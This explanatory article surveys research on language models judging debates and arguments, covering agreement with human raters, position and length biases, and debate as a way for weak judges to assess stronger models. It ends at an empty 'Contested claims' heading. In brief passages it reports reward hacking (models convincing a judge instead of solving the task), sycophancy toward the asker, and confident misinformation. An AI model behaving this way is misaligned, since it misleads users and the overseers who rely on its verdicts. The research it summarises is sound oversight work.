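# Language models as judges of arguments and debates: picking winners, spotting bad faith, and hiding who is speaking

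## What is a model being asked when it is told to pick the winner of an argument?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge amount of text and writes replies to what people type. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are well-known examples. A *model judge* is a language model that reads an argument between other people and gives a *verdict*, which can be a winner, a score for each side, a ranking, or a finding about someone's conduct, such as that one side is arguing dishonestly.

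On the social platform X, anyone can bring xAI's model Grok into a public thread by typing its handle. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these requests from March to May 2025 and used another model to sort them by purpose. Debate requests, in which the user challenged a view or wanted arguments for one, made up 12.5%, and the sample prompts for that category include "Who is right?" Of all requests, 79.8% came in threads that were already running. People who ask who is right, or who won, can mean at least four different things.

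### Four questions inside "who won?"

In competitive debate, the winner is the side that argues better under the rules of the event. Debaters defend the side they are assigned, whatever they believe, and afterwards the judges confer and announce a decision with reasons. The rules leave a lot open. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, written by a long-time competitor and judge, concedes that an eloquent judge could plausibly justify a wide range of decisions in a close round. It also describes a fashion in 2021 and 2022 for very fast speeches full of hard-to-follow arguments.

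Persuading the audience is a different test, and polls before and after the debate can measure it. The same essay recounts a 2019 exhibition match on whether to subsidise preschool, in which Harish Natarajan, a former world finalist, debated IBM's Project Debater, a system built for debating that predates the current generation of language models. Support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62% of the audience, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. By that measure Natarajan won, but 58% voted the machine the more enriching of the two, against 20% for him.

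On the now-defunct website debate.org, voters recorded which side made the more convincing arguments and, separately, which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used those votes to build tests for language models in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* They also point out that scholars have never agreed on what a good argument is. Some define it as one that convinces people, others as one that reaches its conclusion from premises the listener accepts, and others as one that helps to resolve the disagreement reasonably. So even when a model is asked only who argued better, somebody has to choose which definition it should use.

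The question of who is right is about the world, and a verdict on it can be marked correct or incorrect only if there is a *known answer*, a fact that someone can establish independently of the debate. Many disputes, such as whether to subsidise preschool, have no known answer because they depend partly on values. Judging who behaved honestly requires looking at people's aims, since a person argues in *bad faith* when they hide a purpose other than the one they profess, such as wasting the other side's time.

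An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A and B are arguing on a town forum. A writes that the new 30 km/h limit on Mill Road works, because crashes there fell from 14 to 9 in the year after the council introduced it. B replies that the limit has made no difference and that one good year on one road is probably luck, and asks what happened on roads where the limit stayed the same. A doesn't know, but describes taking a daughter across Mill Road to school each morning and says the traffic is much calmer now. B calls that a feeling about one crossing and asks for crash figures from earlier years, then for traffic counts, then for injuries as well as crashes. A admits to having none of these but still thinks the limit works.

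A debate judge would probably pick B, who found the flaw in A's evidence and kept returning to it. But readers moved towards A. Of a hundred who answered a poll, 40 thought the limit worked before they read the thread and 55 thought so afterwards; the school run persuaded them when the numbers had not. Some weeks later the county published a full comparison, which showed that crashes had also fallen by about a third on similar roads with no new limit. If we treat that as the known answer, B was right. B was also arguing in bad faith, having told a friend in a private message that the speed limit didn't matter either way and that the point was to keep A typing until the council's consultation closed at midnight.

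B therefore wins on argument and on the facts, and A wins on persuasion and honesty. If the county's figures had come out differently, A would have been right on the facts even though the thread was the same. A model that receives only the thread will answer all four questions fluently, but it can judge only the quality of the arguments from the text. It has to guess how readers reacted, and to judge who was right and who was honest, it needs the crash figures and the private message, which nobody posted.

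### From transcript to verdict

To have a model judge a debate, someone pastes in the transcript with instructions and gets text back. In each prompt, Rescala and colleagues gave the model a role, set out the proposition and the debate round by round, asked a question, and told the model to reply only "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", however uncertain it was. Their models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all now long superseded) did not reliably comply. Some replies put the label inside a sentence and a few contained no choice, so the researchers wrote rules to extract the answers. They also shortened long debates by dropping rounds from the end until the text fitted the smallest model's limit of 4,096 tokens, or word fragments. The models therefore judged those debates without their endings, but the researchers compared the results with votes from people who had the full debates. Current models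 can take in far longer texts, but the same problem arises when someone pastes in only half a thread.

The wording of the permitted answers matters as much. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of verification requests on X, has a model read threads in which someone called on Grok and return a short structured record. The allowed values for its "verdict" field are true, false, unclear, and refused or hedged. The field records what Grok answered, but a reader who saw only the word "true" in a column headed "verdict" could easily mistake it for a judgment of whether the disputed claim is true.

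A model can be told to compare the two sides or to score each one. In *pairwise* judging, both sides go into one prompt and the model names the better one. In *pointwise* judging, the model scores each side in a separate prompt, say out of ten, and the higher score wins. Pairwise judging suits a quarrel, since side B's posts make little sense without side A's, but one side has to come first in the prompt, and the order can change the verdict. Pointwise judging avoids the direct comparison, but both sides may get the same score.

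Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next. Repeating the prompt shows how firm a verdict is. B in ten runs out of ten is a firmer verdict than B in six out of ten. Repetition does not correct a bias that is present in every run.

To compare a model's verdicts with a person's, researchers count *agreement*, the share of cases in which the two give the same verdict. Raw agreement flatters judges who both favour one answer, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

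$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. Suppose a person and a model each name the winner of the same 100 debates.

| | Model: Pro | Model: Con |
|---|---|---|
| Person: Pro | 60 | 10 |
| Person: Con | 20 | 10 |

They agree on 70 debates, so $p_o$ is 0.70. The person chose Pro 70 times and the model 80 times, and two judges choosing at random at those rates would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 of debates. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. If both judges had split their choices evenly between Pro and Con, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.40.

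In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues had pairs of researchers label the social role that Grok played in a sample of threads. Two pairs reached kappas of 0.78 and 0.74, and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash then reached 0.76 against the human labels on a test set. In a related task, sorting the threads by what the user wanted, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0.60 to 0.70 after the researchers refined the instructions. This sizeable change suggests that any verdict depends on both the model and the prompt. These were labelling tasks, so agreement on who won a debate needs to be measured separately, and even perfect agreement would not show that the judges were right.

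### Who wants a model judge

Many of the people asking are parties to the dispute. Mei and colleagues classified 41,735 interactions with Grok from August to November 2025 by the role Grok played. In 11.2% it was a "truth arbiter", deciding a contested question. In 19.4% it was an "advocate", asked to back a user who was often in the middle of a disagreement with someone else. In another 12.2% it was an "adversary", at odds with a user. Requests for support well outnumbered requests for a ruling, so *sycophancy*, the tendency to favour the asker's side more than the content supports, matters a great deal for this use. The audience is usually small, with half of Grok's replies getting 20 views or fewer after two days.

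Requests to check a fact are more common. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand estimated that X users sent almost 1.4 million of them to Grok and Perplexity between March and September 2025. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) estimated that tens of thousands of users make such requests each day. He advised against relying on Grok for breaking news after seeing it confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran.

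Private quarrels are harder to count, and the evidence is mostly anecdote. Deccan Chronicle's *Couples Call ChatGPT To Clear the Air* describes partners who stop mid-argument to type out their side and wait for mediation, validation or a verdict. Khawaja (2026), in *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, warns that the reply often consolidates one narrative. This may be partly because the model gets only one person's account and has no transcript to judge. A forum quarrel does leave a transcript, but a model may still misread it. In *Really, man?*, a quarrel on the discussion site LessWrong, readers were challenged to run the disputed argument through their own model. One commenter complained that ChatGPT had mistaken whose writing a remark referred to, and wondered whether it had skimmed the debate.

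Debaters want cheap feedback. One member of the debating community offered a "Judging GPT" built on official judging manuals and one person's notes and decisions from around forty rounds. A small website, *Live debates, AI-judged*, pairs strangers to argue a motion, and a model scores the round and gives reasons. Tournament organisers worry that a human judge will feed the round to a model and read out its decision, and some recommend paper notes to prevent this. In law, the attraction is automation. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present Arbitrus, a model-based private arbitrator, and report no hallucinations and only two ungrounded sources in their tests, though a ruling with sound citations can still favour the wrong party. Gandall runs the company that owns the product.

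AI developers, who train models by rewarding good answers, can also use such judges to assign the reward when there is no answer key.

### Hanson's proposal for policy debates

The economist Robin Hanson wants a language model to judge debates about public policy. In *LLM-judged policy debates* (2026), he complains that conventional wisdom on many policies conflicts with specific things that experts in the area know, but experts who mention this get accused of political bias, so the conventional view survives. His draft procedure follows.

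1. Someone picks a policy claim, two debaters willing to argue it, and a model to judge.
2. All three, the model included, write an opening position of under about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
3. Each debater submits an analysis by a deadline, perhaps a day away. It runs to about 2,000 words at most and cites expert sources and results. The model replies with its own analysis of both and a new position.
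4. The debaters respond with fresh analyses and positions, and the model revises again.
5. The debaters submit a third time. The model then gives its final analysis and its verdict.

Hanson expects debate to move the verdict away from conventional wisdom, which a model tends to repeat when asked a plain question about policy. The model also has most of the expert details that conflict with the conventional view, but it does not account for the conflict until someone points it out. The debaters can do this by referring the model to standard results, without having to teach it the field, so Hanson thinks three rounds are enough to make the conflict explicit. After that, the verdict should depend more on how the expert knowledge bears on the claim.

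One commenter objected that models are too easy to manipulate, so the contest would become a game of "magic phrases". The objection has some merit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a report on training models with rewards from a model judge, notes that convincing the judge is often easier than solving the task. Having two models argue against each other before the judge, much as in Hanson's format, mitigated this on mathematics problems with known answers. An opponent with a reason to expose tricks therefore offers some protection, though how much is hard to measure for policy claims, which rarely have known answers.

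Another commenter disputed that people are less likely to accuse a model of bias. The commenter wrote that all sides already do so routinely, and that nobody can refute the charge because onlookers cannot trace how a model reached its verdict. Training also introduces bias, both from the text of the internet and from the manufacturer's filters. Evidence from X supports the commenter. Mei and colleagues found that some users derided Grok as serving Elon Musk, while others derided it as controlled by left-wing ideology and the mainstream media. Hanson had claimed only that models have the advantage "at least for now", and a model with a famous owner may already have lost it. He also suggested that the participants agree beforehand on a framework, such as economic efficiency, and train the model on it. This would remove one ground for complaint, since a loser who had accepted the framework could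 hardly call it biased afterwards.

Hanson wants to know who is right, but the procedure records how far two debaters moved the judge. If the model opens at 30 and closes at 70, they have persuaded it. Whether it is any closer to the truth depends on whether the results they cited are real and bear on the claim, and the procedure assigns only the model and the opposing debater to check that.

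## How often do models and people name the same winner?

Most policy debates have no known answer, so researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The better models pick the same winner as a person roughly as often as two people pick the same winner. This is a low standard, because people who have read the same debate often disagree about who won.

### The first tests, in 2024

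Rescala and colleagues tested how often models matched the majority vote on who had argued more convincingly in 833 political debates from debate.org. The options were Pro, Con and Tie, so random guessing would match the majority a third of the time. GPT-4 matched it in 60.5% of debates, GPT-3.5 in 42.7%, Mistral 7B in 37.7% and Llama 2 in 24.9%. Llama 2 never replied in the requested format, however, so the researchers' rules for extracting answers may sometimes have taken the wrong word as its verdict.

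Individual voters on the site agreed with the majority 60.7% of the time, almost exactly GPT-4's figure. The voters' figure may be inflated, because one of the paper's two descriptions of the measure implies that a voter's own vote counted towards the majority. With about six votes per debate on average, this would raise the measured agreement.

The researchers also combined the four models' answers using logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The combination matched the majority in 61.9% of debates, too small a gain over GPT-4 to mean much. Combining helped more when the task was to guess which side a particular voter agreed with after reading the debate, given facts such as the voter's education and party. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, paid crowd workers 39.9%, and the combination 46.9%. So the models predicted who would be persuaded at least as well as crowd workers did,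 but neither did it well. When the task was to guess voters' views before the debate, GPT-4 was right 42.8% of the time, while a conventional program trained on the voters' traits was right more than 55% of the time.

GPT-4 had read each debate in one go. In *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the model instead reads one speech at a time. It writes an analysis of the first speech, then reads the second alongside that analysis, and so on to the end. It does this separately for the arguments, the sources, the language and, in tournament debates, how the speakers answer each other. After the last speech, the model uses its analyses of each aspect to assess the whole debate, merges these assessments and comments on the result. It then picks the winner in response to a separate prompt.

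The model taking the notes was a version of GPT-3.5 that could handle about 16,000 tokens at once. Tournament debates in the test averaged about 15,000 tokens, and without notes the model completed only 14% of them. Current models can handle far more text, but notes might still help by making the model attend to every speech.

Liang and colleagues built a test called PanelBench from two kinds of debate. One part has 100 written one-on-one debates from the site DebateArt, where voters must explain their votes and moderators supervise them. The researchers coded a Pro win as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a Con win as 1, then measured how far each judge's verdicts fell from the voters' using root mean square error, where 0 is perfect. Debatrix scored 0.42, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, each reading the whole debate, scored 0.47 and 0.51. The voters chose Pro 37 times and Con 56 times, with 7 ties, so a judge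 that answered "tie" every time would have scored 0.48. Plain GPT-4 barely beat that, and Debatrix beat it by a modest margin. Debatrix's note-taking and its use of separate aspects both seem to matter, since note-taking alone scored 0.49 and separate aspects alone scored 0.45.

The other part of PanelBench has 22 knockout debates from university championships in the British Parliamentary format. Four teams take part, two on each side of the motion, and each competes against the other three. Debatrix named a winning team 51.5% of the time and plain GPT-4 34.9%. Picking a team at random would succeed 43% of the time, because in 16 of the debates two teams went through to the next round and the researchers accepted either as correct. GPT-4 did worse than chance largely because of a position effect: it named the last team to speak in 56 of 66 runs. The first team on the opposition side won or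 went through in 16 of the 22 debates, so a judge that always named that team would have been right 73% of the time. With only 22 debates, that pattern could be luck, but it makes Debatrix's 51.5% hard to read as evidence of skill.

*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), by another group, compares Debatrix's results with those of human reviewers in competitive debates, counting ties as agreement. When both debaters were models, Debatrix agreed with the reviewers 66% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 74% of the time. When the researchers added the debates with human debaters, Debatrix's figure fell to 56%, while the reviewers' stayed at 73%. Debatrix must therefore have agreed with the reviewers less than 56% of the time on the debates involving people, which are closer to the quarrels that users paste into a chatbot.

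Agreement was highest when both debaters were models. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, asked three student volunteers to judge 50 debates between a smaller and a larger version of Llama 2. GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs in 43, 41 and 38 debates, or 81% overall. The two versions debated each of 25 topics twice, swapping roles the second time. GPT-4 picked the larger version in both debates on only seven topics, and never picked the smaller one in both. On the other 18 topics, the side of the motion or the speaking order probably decided many of GPT-4's verdicts, and may have influenced the students too.

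### Ranking speeches and scoring them

Judges can also score how good each speech was, rather than only name a winner. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' scores for 631 opening speeches on 76 topics that IBM researchers had collected to evaluate Project Debater. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and Project Debater and various older automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen crowd workers had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues put the same question to 23 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3.

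One study compared models with people in two ways. It first took pairs of crowd workers who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and measured the model's agreement with the remaining person. The measure was weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in scores more than small ones. Some models did as well as the people they replaced, and Qwen 2.5 72B did better. The second comparison checked only whether a model put the speeches in the same order as the crowd's average ratings did. Models with more than about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were much better at this than smaller ones. Asking the larger models to explain their scores generally improved the ordering slightly.

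The two measures can rank models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B because its scores were spread more like people's, but it was worse at ordering the speeches. The stronger models tended to give low scores, especially to speeches written by machines. Qwen 2.5 72B and the crowd both gave the human experts about 4 on average. But Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points lower than the crowd did.

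If people score two speeches 4 and 3, and a model scores them 4 and 1.5, the model has picked the same winner but exaggerated the margin. Someone who asks a chatbot to score both sides of a quarrel should therefore give more weight to which side scored higher than to the size of the gap. Agreement on the winner may also be less impressive than it looks, because telling an expert debater from GPT-2 is easier than choosing between two competent people. When Sternlicht and colleagues tried five strong model judges on newer speeches, all five rated GPT-4.1's speeches above the human experts'. No people rated the newer speeches, so we don't know whether they would have agreed.

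In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) asked 12 models with downloadable weights to pick the better of two arguments rather than score them. The nearly 14,000 pairs came from 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Each comparison concerned logical quality (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the argument would persuade its audience) or dialectical quality (whether it helps to settle the disagreement). Rescala and colleagues had listed similar rival definitions of a good argument. The best model, Llama 70B, agreed with the crowd workers' choices at a kappa of 0.49.

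To turn pairwise choices into a ranking, Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each argument $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the chance that it beats argument $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

An argument of strength 3 would thus beat one of strength 1 three times in four. The correlation between the strengths that best fit the model's choices and those that best fit the crowd's was 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure, where 1 would be perfect. The models changed their answers across three runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases, so repeating the prompt would not remove most of their disagreement with people. But only one crowd worker had judged each pair, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from that worker's own taste.

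### Informal debates

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 informal debates on topics ranging from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the UK should legalise cannabis. An amateur argued with a model in 38 of them, and two models argued in the other 13. Five professional annotators, who did not know that some debaters were models, identified the arguments in each turn. They recorded whether each argument had reasons behind it, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant, how convincing it was, and whether it addressed counterarguments. They also scored each argument from −2 to 2, and named a winner or called a draw at the end of each debate. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-3.5 then did the same task.

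de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models agree with people at close to chance level and don't understand the debates they judge. This is fair for the details of the arguments. The annotators agreed with each other very well on these, with an average kappa of 0.86, while no model averaged more than about 0.3 with them. The models often gave nearly everything the same label, or decided that a passage the annotators had marked as an argument was not one.

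When the annotators picked a winner, their kappa with each other fell to 0.41, though they had agreed closely about the parts of a debate. GPT-4o reached 0.49 with their majority verdict, so it did about as well as they did on the winner despite doing much worse on the parts. It may have responded to an overall impression of each side that people also respond to. If so, its verdicts may be tolerable as predictions of what people will say, but its explanations of them deserve less trust.

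The points and the winner often conflicted too. When an annotator named a winner, that side also had the most points 73% of the time. The models averaged 55%, and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 were both below 40%. This may be partly because de Wynter and Yuan asked for the points and the winner in separate prompts, so the model named the winner without access to the points it had awarded. Many users ask for scores in one chat and a winner in another, and they may well get two different winners.

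The models also rarely called a draw. The human annotators called a draw in 24% of the debates, GPT-4o in 2%, o3-mini in 4%, and the other two models in none. A judge that never calls a draw can agree with these annotators at most 76% of the time. Users who want to know whether a debate was close probably need to ask that directly.

### How much agreement is possible

A model cannot agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on getting models to write better arguments, showed 288 people pairs of arguments and asked which was more persuasive. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of judges, was 0.118. A model judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time.

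| Test | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Rescala and colleagues, GPT-4 | 60.5%, with the majority | 60.7%, one voter with the majority |
| *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Debatrix, all debates | 56% | 73% |
| de Wynter and Yuan, GPT-4o | kappa 0.49, with the majority | kappa 0.41, one annotator with another |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 72%, with the majority | 56%, one person with another |

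The last two rows compare the model with a majority of people, but compare each person with another individual. A majority is easier to agree with because individual quirks partly cancel out, so the model's apparent lead over people in these rows is based on an uneven comparison.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that for every pair of arguments, each person has a two-in-three chance of choosing the one that most people prefer. Two people will then make the same choice, whether the popular one or the unpopular one, with probability

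$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

which is the figure in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. Now imagine an ideal judge who always knows which argument most people prefer. It would agree with any one person 67% of the time and with the majority of a five-person panel 79% of the time. It would miss the rest because a panel of five sometimes favours the less popular argument by luck. So 72% agreement with a majority can look better than human while still falling short of what a good judge of public opinion could do.

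Five raters per debate is a lot for this kind of research. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used that many for 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. The model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters and won 51.2% of the time, as judged by raters who saw anonymised debates. If these raters disagreed as much as the people in the calculation, about a fifth of the panel verdicts would go against the side that most people would have chosen, and a model judge that chose that side would be marked wrong.

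The raters' opinions on the motion also tended to move towards the side they named as the winner. The better side may have persuaded them, or they may have given the win to whichever side had persuaded them. Either way, arguing better and persuading the audience are harder to separate in practice than in principle, and some of the disagreement between raters may come from their prior beliefs.

A fairer way to compare a model with people is to take one person out of a panel and see whether the model or that person agrees more with the rest. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also includes this test, and the model did at least as well as the person in 84% of comparisons. This is good evidence that a model can stand in for an average rater on short persuasive arguments. But two raters would disagree 44% of the time, so an average rater is not a very reliable judge.

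### Arguments on Reddit

Prepared debates are a poor guide to arguments on a forum, which follow no set format and often end without a vote. Reddit's ChangeMyView forum does record an outcome. People post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Researchers have used these deltas to test whether models can recognise a winning reply.

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) reports weak results for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2. Given a plain prompt, the models correctly picked the reply that had earned the delta between 53.5% and 61.2% of the time, while guessing between the two replies would give 50%. Prompts that directed them to particular persuasion strategies helped Llama most, raising its accuracy from 53.5% to 61.3%. Gemini 2 gained less than three points,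 and no model reached 64%.

A delta records only one person's reaction, so this doesn't show that the models are bad at judging arguments. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that only the original poster awards it and that it almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind. A stubborn poster may not award a delta to an excellent reply, while another may award one to a mediocre reply that mentions something new to them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) explicitly prompts the model to act as an outside observer and predict whether the reply changed the poster's view. A good prediction depends on the poster as well as the arguments, and the model's only information about the poster is a single post.

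On another Reddit forum, AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. The comment with the most votes decides the verdict. In *Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation*, Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues tried to predict the verdict in 823 threads. Mistral 7B classified each comment as supporting or attacking the one above it. A formula then used the strength of the comments, working up the reply tree, to score the claim that the poster was not in the wrong. On threads held back for testing, the best version reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.64 for always predicting "not in the wrong". F1 combines how many of the "not in the wrong" verdicts the method found with how often it was right when it predicted one.

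However, the method uses the comments in which people give their verdicts, so it is closer to counting opinions than to judging the conflict. An earlier program that Oluokun and colleagues describe was 86% accurate at classifying comments but only 62% accurate at classifying the original posts. Someone who pastes their own account of an argument into a chatbot is giving it the harder task. Oluokun and colleagues left it to later work to test a language model that judges the threads directly.

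### Why the results differ

The models agreed with people least on British Parliamentary debates, even though these are the most formal, with rules and clear sides. Agreement seems to depend more on how far the verdict requires following replies. Large models ranked opening speeches, which stand alone, much as people did. In a tournament debate with eight speeches, a team can lose because it failed to answer a point made half an hour earlier, and a judge who doesn't keep track of this may favour whoever spoke last. Long forum threads present the same difficulty and usually have less signposting.

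Agreement also depends on who the human judges are. Website voters decide for themselves what counts as convincing, while a championship panel shares a manual and confers before deciding. A model could disagree with the panel simply because it doesn't know the panel's standards. But even with the same detailed definitions, de Wynter and Yuan's professional annotators often disagreed about the winner. To turn many small judgments into one verdict, they had to decide which points mattered most, and their instructions didn't cover that.

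Agreement also depends on what the judge has been shown. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and models assessing the same claims about COVID-19 agreed 68% of the time after a debate, but only 52% of the time after advice from a single adviser. Giving the models a description of the person they were standing in for raised agreement in the single-adviser case to 65%. A model may thus need less information about a person to reach the same conclusion as them when it is given both sides.

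Agreement has risen as models have improved, but not steadily. GPT-4 was 18 percentage points ahead of GPT-3.5 on the debate.org votes, and larger models clearly did better in Sternlicht and colleagues' tests. Yet o3, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, ranked speeches poorly in those tests. Skill at mathematics and code doesn't automatically bring a model's judgments of speeches closer to the public's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference that agreement rates don't capture. In debates with known answers, people improve their judgments by following the debate, while weaker models do not.

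Most of the models in these tests are now out of date. De Wynter and Yuan tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and Sternlicht and colleagues tested none newer than the spring of 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may well agree with people more often, particularly on long debates, where the older models lost track. They have less room to improve on short arguments, because people disagree so much with each other about those.

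*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) tested systems that look up evidence as they debate and found that frontier model judges often gave very similar verdicts, partly because some of the judges belonged to the same family and had probably learned from much the same text. Their consensus was not a reliable guide to the official scores, and the gap was largest on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, which is to say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for. Agreement among three chatbots on a winner is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people.

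## Does the declared winner tend to be right?

A verdict that matches most people's opinion can still be wrong. Researchers measure how often a model judge picks the correct side by staging debates on questions with known answers. The judge must not already know the answer, or its verdict would reflect only that knowledge. Researchers therefore often give the debaters information that the judge lacks.

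### A story the judge has not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued over three rounds, one for each answer. The judge, a model or a person, read only the arguments. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

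For comparison, a single model that had read the story acted as an adviser, arguing for one answer while the judge asked questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. The debaters and advisers were GPT-4-Turbo, which newer models surpassed long ago.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
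| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. Human judges of the debates did better than model judges that couldn't read the story, but Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts.

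The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by having the model write many versions of each argument and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. They measured the effect with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers ($E_C$) and another for defending incorrect ones ($E_I$). When two debaters meet, the correct side wins with probability

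$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_I - E_C)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points would mean winning 64% of the time. The correct side had the lead, and it grew as the debaters became more persuasive. With a single adviser the opposite happened, and more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Persuasive skill thus helped the judge only when there was an opponent.

Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and it was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both, so the debaters' own words mostly helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Someone in a forum argument can do the same, and the model judge may have no way to check.

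The model judges were also biased towards longer arguments, even when these were worse, and they changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places. They sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to. They were also overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed after a swap. People were underconfident, but they tended to be right more often when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of the verdicts on them were correct.

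When people picked the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. This happened even though the debaters were copies of the same model. In an ordinary argument, one person may be much better at arguing than the other, so the side that is right will probably lose more often than it did here.

### When the judge can check the answer

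A model judging an argument on a public topic often has as much information as the people arguing, so the debate can help mainly by pointing out something the model would have missed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and on puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one grid into another. A model wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge read the same defence without a critic's response.

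Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers, so that the judge couldn't score well by approving every answer. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
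|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. These two differences always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gain also depends on the prompt, as the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14 with a simpler one.

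Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message. In the pairs that gained, judges who read only that message agreed with judges who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second independent adviser arguing for its own answer did not have the same effect, so the critic's benefit did not come just from giving the judge more text.

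A correct objection can lead a judge to reject a faulty program, but the judge can also wrongly dismiss it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a problem that asks for a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposed program rejected totals below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge traced the case $n = 3$, $s = 3$, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. On another problem, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n = 0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection with high confidence, citing a special case that did not exist in the code.

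### Contested claims

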